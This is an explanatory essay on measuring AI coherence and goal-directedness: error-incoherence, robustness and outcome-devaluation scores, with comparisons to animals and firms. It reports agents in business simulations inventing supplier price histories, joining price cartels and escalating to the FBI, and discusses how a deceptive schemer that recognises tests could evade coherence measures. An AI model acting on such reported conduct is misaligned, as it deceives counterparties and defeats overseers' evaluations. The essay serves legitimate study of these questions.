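The first term on the right is the square of the *bias*, which is how far the average answer is from the right one. The second is the *variance*, which is how much the answers differ from their own average. The first scale has a squared bias of 900 and no variance, and the second has no bias and a variance of 900.

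Statisticians usually apply the decomposition to a training method, by training many models and comparing them. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model on the same task repeatedly. They define error-incoherence as the total variance over all questions divided by the total error.

We can write an answer to a multiple-choice question with four options as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Its error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer. A wrong answer has an error of 2, because it differs by 1 on both the chosen option and the correct one. The average answer lists how often the entity chose each option.

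| Behaviour on one question | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses uniformly among the four | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise always the same slip | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the average answer is 0.9 on the right option and 0.1 on the wrong one. The squared bias is therefore 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the remaining 0.18 of the error is variance.

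The entity that is nearly always right has the highest error-incoherence, and there is a simple reason for this. Suppose an entity gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. Its error is 2(1 − p), its squared bias is 2(1 − p)², and its variance is the difference, 2p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p. With only two answers in play, error-incoherence on a single question is just the success rate. (If p is 1 there is no error to divide, and the score is undefined.)

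Over many such questions, the score also depends on how the successes are spread. If m is the average success rate and s² is the variance of the success rates between questions, the average of p(1 − p) is m − m² − s². Dividing by the average failure rate, 1 − m, gives

error-incoherence = m − s²/(1 − m).

Two students each get half their answers right on a true-or-false test. One tosses a coin for every question, so s² is 0 and the score is 0.5. The other knows half the answers and has a fixed misconception about the rest, so s² is 0.25 and the score is 0.5 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.

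The score also depends on whether researchers ask an entity to pick one option or to state a probability for each. An entity that gives all four options 25 per cent every time scores 0, because its answer never varies, while an equally unsure entity that has to pick one scores 0.5.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version that uses logarithms of the stated probabilities instead of squared differences. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, they add 10⁻¹² to each probability. An entity that picks uniformly at random among four options scores about 0.93 on this version instead of 0.5, and the entity in the last row of the table scores almost exactly 1. They found the same general trends with both versions, but the scores are not interchangeable.

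### What Hägele and colleagues tested

The experiments date from the summer of 2025 and cover Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Developers have since released several newer generations of models.

Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On the two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), the researchers put ten different sets of example questions before each question and sampled three answers for each set. The variance on these tests therefore includes the effect of irrelevant changes to the prompt as well as chance.

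The models also tried to fix 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, which uses automatic tests to check whether the repaired program works. Each test either passes or fails, so the two-answer formula applies exactly. A test that passes in 27 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9.

Hägele and colleagues also asked the models about safety, for example whether they would object to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to one such question on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

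Finally, they trained small models of their own to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. They ran each model from 4,096 starting points, for 2,048 steps each time, and measured how far from the bottom it ended up. The models always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so the variance came from the different starting points, not from random sampling.

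### Failures scatter more when models reason for longer

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. In every setting, failures varied more on questions with longer reasoning or, for software problems, on those where the model took more actions. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models showed almost the same trend whatever their size.

A commenter on the critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought this finding was trivial, because models reason for longer and make more mistakes on harder questions. But more mistakes do not by themselves raise error-incoherence. In the two-answer case, a lower success rate lowers the score unless the successes also become more evenly spread across questions. The finding therefore suggests that the models were less often consistently right or consistently wrong on hard questions.

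To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length of reasoning. Accuracy was about the same in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher for the longer attempts. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests this may be because a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a longer one can justify more of them. The extra variation would then come from the questions rather than the models, and the experiment can't rule this out.

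*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that models lose track of information they read much earlier. It distinguishes this from failing to look for information that was easy to get, and from having all the information and still choosing badly. It proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. If it does, the model was still pursuing the goal but had forgotten a detail. The post contains no results, so its prediction that forgetting explains most of the scatter is a guess.

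Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, whereas error-incoherence rose when models reasoned for longer unprompted. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget may give a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes. Whether or not they are right, the length of the reasoning alone doesn't seem to cause scattered failures.

### Larger models give mixed results

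As the Qwen3 models got larger, their failures on easy MMLU questions became more alike. Their failures on the hardest questions stayed about as scattered or became more so, though that trend was noisy. The Gemma3 family showed a similar pattern, but Llama3's failures on the hardest questions did not become more scattered as the models got larger.

This pattern could arise from success rates alone, even if the models pursue goals equally consistently. Suppose a small model never solves a set of hard problems and a larger one solves each of them 30 per cent of the time. In the two-answer case, error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.3. Now suppose both models always get one of ten easy questions wrong in the same way. If the small model is right 90 per cent of the time on each of the other nine, its error-incoherence is 0.43. If the larger one is right 99 per cent of the time on each, its error-incoherence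 is only 0.08, because the repeated mistake accounts for nearly all of its errors.

The imitation experiment gave a clearer result. As models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of their error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that these models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The critique objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a different aim. Small models got stuck on the way down, which also reduced their variance. The objection is good because a model that stalls halfway down isn't necessarily aiming for that point.

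The critique also objects that the paper emphasised cases where larger models scored as less coherent, even though most of the experiments showed no change or the reverse. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. Those two are the imitation experiment and his 2023 survey of opinions, and the survey did not measure repeated failures. For ordinary language models, the evidence supports only his more cautious conclusion that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less scattered.

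### Averaging attempts

Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias, so it doesn't help an entity that always makes the same mistake. If the attempts are independent, averaging E of them divides the variance by E. For the entity that is right nine times in ten, averaging nine attempts cuts the variance from 0.18 to 0.02. The squared bias stays at 0.02, so the error falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

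Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance of these averages fell in inverse proportion to group size, as the theory predicts. They point out that averaging is often impractical when a model acts in the world, since actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

### Other measurements of the same thing

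*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the raw data from these experiments and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend to error-incoherence. The two trends need not contradict each other, because as models improve, the total amount of variation can fall while its share of the remaining error rises.

They also argue that a perfectly coherent entity can vary its answers, either because it reads an ambiguous question differently each time or because it is indifferent between the answers. They cite a study in which GPT-4o, given a neutral option, chose it in every comparison between saving people of different nations. Some of the variation in earlier studies that forced models to pick a nation may therefore have reflected indifference.

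To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They sampled each model 20 times per question and had another language model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Their score is the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0. If 15 take one position and 5 another, it is 0.56. No right answer is needed, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer also gets 0.

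Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, and took a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. Models that researchers had trained further on narrow material, such as insecure computer code, did much worse. When asked 20 times who it was, one of them gave five incompatible identities. Some of these models had also become worse at mathematics, so the training may have damaged them more generally. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim to have shown that the leading models are coherent. The questions were also clear and mostly not difficult, whereas Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter on hard questions.

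Ambiguous instructions explain only some of the variation in longer tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that clearer instructions made agents that operate a computer more reliable, but that the agents could still behave differently on repeated runs of a well-specified task. The paper suggests that they chose a different plan each time, and that some plans were less likely to fail than others.

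*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on two sets of tasks. One of its measures, *outcome consistency*, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the model always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the model passes it half the time.

| Success rate on one task | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence with two answers |
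|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.9 |

Outcome consistency does not distinguish rare failures from rare successes, while error-incoherence is high when failures are rare and low when successes are rare. Rabanser and colleagues combined outcome consistency with other measures and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

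*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of whether agents can carry out AI research, shows how easy it is to mix up the two kinds of score. An agent beat the best existing method in only 1 of 15 runs, and the paper likens this variability to the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues describe. But if each run is scored only on whether the agent beat that method, its success rate was 0.07, so its error-incoherence can't be above 0.07 and its failures were highly consistent by that measure. The agent's scores on individual tasks varied a lot between runs, so a measure that used those scores could give a very different result.

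### What a high or low score says about goals

Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and much of the criticism concerns this step. According to the critique, both a rock and a broken model that always gives the same answer count as extremely coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but said that the score for a rock is undefined until someone specifies what the rock was meant to achieve. The score does require a target, but anyone can supply one. If a rock's task is to roll uphill, it fails identically every time and scores 0. A low score is therefore compatible with having no goal. To find out whether the entity has one, an observer would have to see whether it adjusts when the task changes.

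Another commenter objected that random behaviour is sometimes the best behaviour. A player who always throws rock in rock-paper-scissors soon loses, and the safest strategy is to choose at random, with equal odds for each move. Paolo Domenici and colleagues (2008) found something similar in cockroaches, which flee in one of several preferred directions, at roughly 90, 120, 150 and 180 degrees from the threat. This makes it hard for a predator to learn where they will go. If an observer treated one direction as correct, a cockroach that was good at surviving would look erratic.

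This objection doesn't affect the results on GPQA or SWE-bench, where varying the answer has no such advantage, but it limits where else we can use the measure. An observer could avoid the problem by scoring whether the cockroach escaped instead of which way it ran, but would then need to know how often the best possible strategy succeeds.

Another example in the critique is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 1, even though it rarely does anything wrong. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be reassuring, because any unintended goal the model pursued would vary across copies of the model and over time. This reply assumes that the errors come from pursuing goals. They may instead be slips in arithmetic, in which case the score is not evidence about the model's goals. A high score also doesn't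 mean that a model is unreliable overall, because it measures only the share of the model's error that comes from variance.

The critic also accuses the paper of ruling out by assumption *deceptive schemers*, meaning AI systems that behave well while being tested in order to pursue another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer consistently produces an outcome its developers don't want, so its failures would show up as bias. That is true if the test includes situations in which the schemer acts on its real goal. But a schemer that recognises a test will answer as correctly as it can, so the test will measure only its honest mistakes, which may be as scattered as any other system's. The reply therefore does not resolve the critic's worry that such a system would look incoherent but friendly.

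The author who offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for the measure also listed two kinds of coherence that the experiments had not studied. One is how few errors a model makes. The other is whether the errors within a single run resemble each other. They could do so even when errors differ between runs, because a model could pursue one odd goal throughout each run and a different one in the next. The paper's original abstract used the term "incoherence", and the revised version defines "error-incoherence" instead. Sohl-Dickstein said the team had also changed its blog post to make clear that the measure is separate from the overall error rate and from how consistent successful runs are.

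Hägele and colleagues still regard their results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They add that the coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem.

### Animals and firms cannot start again

A researcher can run a language model 30 times from the same starting point, but an animal remembers the last trial and may be more tired or less hungry by the next one. Suppose a rat takes the wrong turn on its first ten trials, works out where the food is and takes the right turn on the next ten. Its success rate is 0.5, so its error-incoherence is 0.5, the same as for a rat that turns at random. The score doesn't depend on the order of the trials, so it counts learning as noise.

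Neuroscientists reduce this problem by training animals until their performance is stable, but variation remains. Leslie Osborne, Stephen Lisberger and William Bialek (2005) had monkeys follow a target with their eyes as it repeated the same movements many times. Errors in judging the target's speed, direction and timing, plus a little background noise that was also present when the eyes were still, could explain nearly 92 per cent of the variance in the eye movements. The monkeys seem to have been trying to do the same thing each time but seeing the target slightly differently.

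Mark Churchland, Afsheen Afshar and Krishna Shenoy (2006) found another source of variation in monkeys making a well-practised reach. Small differences in brain activity before the movement predicted differences in the reach, and the researchers estimated that at least half of the variation probably arose during preparation. Neither result suggests that the monkeys' goals changed between trials. Someone who saw only the variance could not tell whether it came from a change of goal or from errors in perception or planning.

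Another option is to test many near-identical animals once each instead of testing one animal repeatedly, but this can make individual bias look like variance. Sean Buchanan, Jamey Kain and Benjamin de Bivort (2015) tracked hundreds of fruit flies and found that some strongly preferred to turn left and others to turn right. These preferences lasted for life and appeared even in inbred strains whose members were genetically almost identical. If each fly makes only one turn, the strain looks random, although many of its members are quite predictable.

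Researchers measuring a firm's coherence face the same choice between repeating a decision and comparing members. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe *noise audits*, in which an organisation gives the same cases to several employees who judge them independently. They audited an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent when pricing the same risk. The median difference was 55 per cent of the average of the two prices, so one underwriter might quote 9,500 dollars and another 16,700. Among claims adjusters, the median difference was 43 per cent.

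An audit can measure this variation without knowing the right price, but it needs that price to calculate error-incoherence. The two quotes average 13,100 dollars, and their variance is 3,600². If the right price was 12,000 dollars, the squared bias is 1,100² and variance makes up 91 per cent of the error. If the right price was 20,000 dollars, variance makes up only 21 per cent.

As with the flies, variation between employees may hide consistency within each one. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein discuss a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges set sentences for 16 imaginary cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and the sentences for a given case had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. About half of the variance came from some judges being harsher overall than others. A defendant who doesn't know which judge will hear the case faces something like a lottery, but a harsh judge may be pursuing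 a clear idea of justice every time. Whether the variation between judges counts as incoherence depends on whether we are measuring the court system or the individual judge.

Asking the same person twice is closer to what Hägele and colleagues did, provided that the person has forgotten the first answer. In another study that the three describe, software developers estimated how long the same task would take on two separate occasions. Their two estimates differed by 71 per cent on average, so one person's judgements can be very inconsistent.

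Neither method works for a decision that a firm makes only once, such as a merger. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein suggest treating a one-off decision as a recurring decision that is made only once. That may be good advice for the people making it, but an observer still has only one outcome. The average of a single attempt is the attempt itself, so the formula attributes all the error to bias and gives every failed merger an error-incoherence of 0.

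## Robustness to obstacles and sensitivity to the goal's value

Repeating a task shows how much an entity's failures vary, but testing whether it was pursuing a goal requires changing the task. One test is to block the usual route to the goal. An entity pursuing the goal should then look for another route. A second test is to leave the route open but make the goal worthless, in which case the entity should stop. Much behaviour passes only one of these tests.

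### Romeo and the iron filings

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo's pursuit of Juliet with iron filings moving towards a magnet. Both take the straightest line when nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but Romeo will climb over or go round a wall that separates him from Juliet. James concluded that the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if that path is clear, whereas Romeo has a fixed goal and can change his path.

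Later philosophers turned this contrast into definitions that don't mention minds. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), held that behaviour is goal-directed if it would still have suited the circumstances had they been different. For example, a hunter is aiming at a bird if the gun would have pointed elsewhere had the bird flown elsewhere. Ernest Nagel developed a similar account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and *Teleology Revisited* (1977). Daniel McShea's *Upper-directed systems* (2012) builds on both accounts. It defines *persistence* as a tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance, and *plasticity* as a tendency to find such a path from many starting points. A rat shows persistence if it still gets to the food after an experimenter puts it in the wrong corridor halfway through a run. It shows plasticity if it can find the food from any entrance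 to the maze.

Few people would say a marble in a bowl is trying to reach the bottom, yet it passes both tests. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it still ends up there if someone nudges it on the way down.

Nagel answered that a goal-directed system needs parts that can vary independently. A mammal usually shivers when it gets cold, but it can be cold without shivering if a drug paralyses its muscles. The marble's position on the side of the bowl fixes the force that brings it back, so no separate part makes the correction.

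A harder obstacle also distinguishes the marble from Romeo. The marble rolls back to the bottom of the bowl after a nudge, but if the side of the bowl has a ridge, the marble stops behind it, because getting past would mean first moving uphill. But a bacterium swimming towards sugar may also spend a long time in a dead end, so this test doesn't cleanly separate living things from marbles.

McShea treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. He also argues that a larger structure typically surrounds and guides a goal-directed entity, as the food gradient does for the bacterium swimming in it. The bowl seems to guide the marble in the same way, so it is hard to exclude the marble altogether on this view. An observer who only wants a measure can accept that and give the marble a low score.

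### Scoring robustness

A simple *robustness score* is

performance after changes that leave the goal intact / performance before them.

Suppose a rat finds the food on 90 per cent of runs. The experimenter then blocks its usual path and opens a longer one, and the rat succeeds on 72 per cent. Its score is the second rate divided by the first, or 0.8. A rat that succeeds on only 30 per cent of runs both before and after the change would score 1, because it depends less on one route, even though it is worse at finding food.

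But a rat that wanders at random may also score 1, because it never depended on a route. The observer can correct for this by subtracting the success rate of random wandering from both figures, as Everitt and colleagues do with random returns. Each maze needs its own baseline, since blocking a path can also change how often random wandering succeeds. If it succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time in both mazes, the first rat scores 59.5/77.5 = 0.77, and the wandering rat scores 0/0, which is undefined.

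The subtraction doesn't remove the effect of ability. A rat that is desperate for food but can't work out the detour gets a low score, just like one that loses interest.

The score also depends on a guess about the goal, because the observer has to decide which changes leave the goal intact. Suppose an experimenter moves food from a dark corner to a bright one, leaving a scent trail. One rat follows the food, and another goes to the dark corner as before. If the goal is food, the first rat is robust to the move and the second is not. If the goal is darkness, moving the food is an irrelevant change, so the second rat is robust and the first is not.

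An observer who doesn't know the goal could calculate the score for several candidate goals and choose the one that scores highest, but this method favours vague goals. The rat achieves "be somewhere in the maze" after every change that leaves it in the maze, so that goal always scores 1 before a baseline is subtracted.

### Rewording a task

The easiest change to make when testing a language model is to reword its instructions. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of questions, such as spacing and punctuation. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats.

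Some of this sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. Andong Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation came from rigid marking, which rejected correct answers given in an unexpected form. When a language model judged the answers instead, accuracy varied much less between templates. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, so their figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the marking problem applies to any robustness score that a program calculates.

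Even when a task is reworded faithfully, a model may perform worse either because it pursued the same goal less well or because it understood the new wording as a different task. In the second case, the drop in performance does not show a lack of persistence.

### Rotating a grid

Arghal and colleagues avoid that ambiguity in their grid experiments by changing the layout and keeping the instructions the same. They reflected each grid, rotated it, swapped its rows with its columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. All four changes preserve the length of the shortest route and the number of walls. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference on any of their measures.

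This is good evidence of plasticity, but not of persistence, because the researchers made every change before the run began. The model could also see the whole grid. When the researchers hid distant squares until the model came near, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen. The more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking had most of the same problems. The researchers suspected that the models had not been trained on similar tasks, and left this version for later work. So the result may not extend to obstacles that a model discovers on the way, like those Romeo faced.

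Distractions had a small effect. In one set of grids, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of them, compared with 75.5 per cent when there was no key. The robustness score is the ratio of these two success rates, 71.4/75.5 = 0.95.

The researchers trained a small network, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The probe was right for about 70 per cent of squares and usually placed the goal close to its true position. They then calculated the best move on this map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the map.

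A poor map could therefore explain more than half of the errors. But there are only four possible moves, and in an open grid two of them are often equally good, so some matches would occur by chance. Changing the model's internal activity at a single layer also did not change its moves, so the model may not use the map even though a probe can read it.

### Running a simulated business

Simulated businesses test persistence more directly, because things go wrong while the agent is working. Their designers often describe them as measuring *long-term coherence*. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define an agent as coherent when its actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan, and it doesn't drift, forget commitments or take actions that contradict each other.

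In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models 500 dollars and a simulated vending machine that cost 2 dollars a day. The models had to order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average net worth of 2,218 dollars, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

Every model broke down in some runs. In its shortest run, Sonnet tried to stock the machine with goods that had not arrived yet. It sent emails announcing that the business was closing, then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the daily fee. The breakdown began with a false belief about a delivery, although it looks like the loss of a goal. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when such breakdowns happened and when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so they doubted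 that limited memory was the cause.

Newer models are steadier. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version from the same company, lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Andon Labs tells the agent that only its final bank balance counts. GPT-6 Astra leads the company's table with an average of 15,515 dollars, and the best models use their tools at a constant rate all year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its *Vending-Bench 2* page that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach about 63,000 dollars. If the leading models don't slacken, most of that gap probably comes from how well they trade.

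A low balance may also mean that a model refused to use some profitable methods. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 performed worse than earlier models but also behaved better, joining price cartels less often. Good behaviour can't explain every lower balance, however. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 and the older Opus 5 averaged $11,182, even though Opus 5.5 gave suppliers invented price histories.

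*AutoVend* (2026), another simulation of vending machines, points out that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MerchantBench*, therefore recorded activity as well as money. Their agents ran an online shop for 365 simulated days and could act every 12 hours. Suppliers raised prices or withdrew products, and refunds and bad reviews arrived long after the decisions that caused them. They tested eight models, each with two kinds of surrounding software. ReAct is a minimal loop, and Hermes adds memory, planning and the ability to run code.

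The activity figure in the table is the share of these 12-hour windows in which the agent used at least one tool, measured over its least active 30 days. Each row averages three runs.

| Who ran the shop | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Activity in the least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| People with no experience of online selling | 217.6 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59.5 | 22.2% |
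| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52.9 | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct | 40.9 | 99.4% |
| A program with fixed rules | 24.5 | 100% |

The fixed program never slowed down, yet it earned the least of the five. Qwen3.7-Max, the most successful model configuration, was often idle, though its results varied so much between its three runs that its lead is uncertain. Across all 16 configurations, those that used tools more tended to earn more. Still, activity is not the same as persistence towards a goal, since an agent can stay busy with things that don't help.

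Shi and colleagues describe agents that stopped looking for new products and only reacted to problems with suppliers. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, although it still had useful options. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. Stopping would have been sensible if the shop had been beyond saving. The model's mistake was to judge that nothing would work, so its long inactivity is weaker evidence of a loosely held goal than it appears.

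To turn such results into a robustness score, researchers would need to run the same year without the refunds and late deliveries and compare the earnings. They would also need to start each agent afresh. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that a system that accumulates memories is no longer the one that was tested, and that its objectives may shift under the pressures of real operations.

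### Why a time horizon is not a measure of persistence

The best-known measure of how long a task an AI system can complete comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. As the blog emptysqua.re explains, METR gives tasks to people and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, then gives the same tasks to models. It fits a curve of roughly the form

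P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2. A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the model works for 12 hours. It may finish in far less time.

A model's horizon can grow because it makes fewer mistakes or because it recovers from more of them. Suppose a task has many steps, any uncorrected mistake ruins it, and one model makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps without correcting any. That model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. A second model that makes half as many mistakes has an even chance of completing 138. So does a third that makes as many mistakes as the first but corrects half of them. The second is more skilful and the third more persistent in McShea's sense, yet they have the same horizon. Some tasks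 also take people a long time because they require rare knowledge, not because they have many steps.

METR's tasks contain few of the obstacles that would test persistence. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways they differ from real work. The tasks involve no other agents, few punish mistakes, and few require careful use of a limited resource.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and adds much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and estimates near the top of METR's range have been very uncertain. In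 *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours.

The update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none useful. A lack of persistence seems unlikely to explain this if the same generation of models can complete a week of checkable work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's records of its own research show far shorter horizons than METR's tests. Even if he is right, we can't tell from the horizons alone whether they reflect missing skills, unclear aims or a failure to keep going.

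### Making the goal worthless

Nobody can make the bottom of the bowl worthless to a marble. Psychologists can do this with an animal and its food, using a procedure called *outcome devaluation*. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson introduced the best-known version in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981). It has three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also received another kind for free, whatever they did.
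2. With the lever out of reach, some of the rats ate the kind of pellet they had worked for and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The other rats received the injection after eating the free kind. Each group developed an aversion to the pellets that preceded its illness.
3. The lever returned, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The rats with an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness in general could not explain the difference. Pressing delivered no pellets in the last stage, so the rats could not learn then that it now led to something nasty. A rat could press less only by combining two things it had learned separately: that the lever produced these pellets and that these pellets were now bad.

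We can express the result as a score:

1 − (pressing by rats whose reward is now worthless / pressing by rats whose reward kept its value).

For example, if the first group pressed 4 times a minute and the second pressed 10 times, the score would be 0.6. If both pressed 10 times a minute, the score would be 0, meaning that the pressing didn't depend on the food's value.

Adams found such insensitivity in 1982, when he varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as the control group. Psychologists call this insensitive pressing a *habit*. The usual explanation is that the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing directly, without any expectation of food.

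Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005) explained the difference using two kinds of learning program. A *model-based* program stores what each action leads to and works out an action's value when choosing, so a change in the value of food affects its next choice. A *model-free* program stores only a running estimate of how good each action has been. After the food becomes worthless, that estimate changes only when the program takes the action again and gets a bad result.

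More training does not always produce habits. Yutaka Kosaki and Anthony Dickinson (2010) trained rats extensively on two actions that earned different foods. When one food was then devalued, the rats less often performed the action that had earned it. Having a choice between rewards may keep an animal attentive to what each action earns.

### Robust habits

Habitual behaviour can be robust to obstacles. A rat that presses a lever out of habit may still reach it from any part of the cage and go round anything in its way, even though it no longer wants the food. An observer who tested only for robustness would wrongly conclude that the rat was working for food.

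A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees when someone opens a window, and it goes on heating after the owners have moved out. The warmth has then lost its value to the owners, but nothing has changed for the thermostat, and the devaluation test requires a change in what the outcome is worth to the entity itself. With rats, experimenters can check this by offering the pellets and seeing whether the rats eat them. There is no equivalent check for a thermostat, so its score is better left undefined than set at zero.

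Behaviour can also be sensitive to a goal's value without being robust to obstacles. Someone who drives to a shop for ice cream and turns back at the first closed road may still turn round at once on hearing that the shop has run out.

### Habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported the effect of overtraining in people. Participants pressed buttons for snacks for either one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days did not.

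Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) tried to produce this shift in five experiments, reported in *Shifting the balance between goals and habits*. Two repeated the study by Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, two trained people to avoid something unpleasant, and one rewarded them for correct responses. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five.

People may have habits even when these experiments don't find them. A few days of laboratory training may be too little to form one, and participants who have just eaten their fill of a snack may guess what the experimenter is looking for. People may also override a habit when they have time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols, then changed which key went with which symbol. After long practice, people often pressed the old key if they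 had to respond very quickly, but seldom if they could take their time.

In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale kind as of the fresh, although they disliked it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. A person's sensitivity to a goal's value can therefore depend on the setting, and a single score would not show the difference.

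### A charity that reached its goal

Organisations sometimes go through something like devaluation when they achieve their goal. In 1938, President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to fight polio. The charity, which became known as the March of Dimes after its fundraising campaign, paid for much of the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine. Results from a large 1954 trial, released in April 1955, showed that the vaccine was effective. Cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

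The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), when the foundation's future was still undecided. He argued that an organisation that reaches its goal may take up a new one instead of dissolving, which he called the *succession of goals*. In 1958, the foundation announced that it would turn to birth defects and arthritis, and it kept its local branches and annual appeal.

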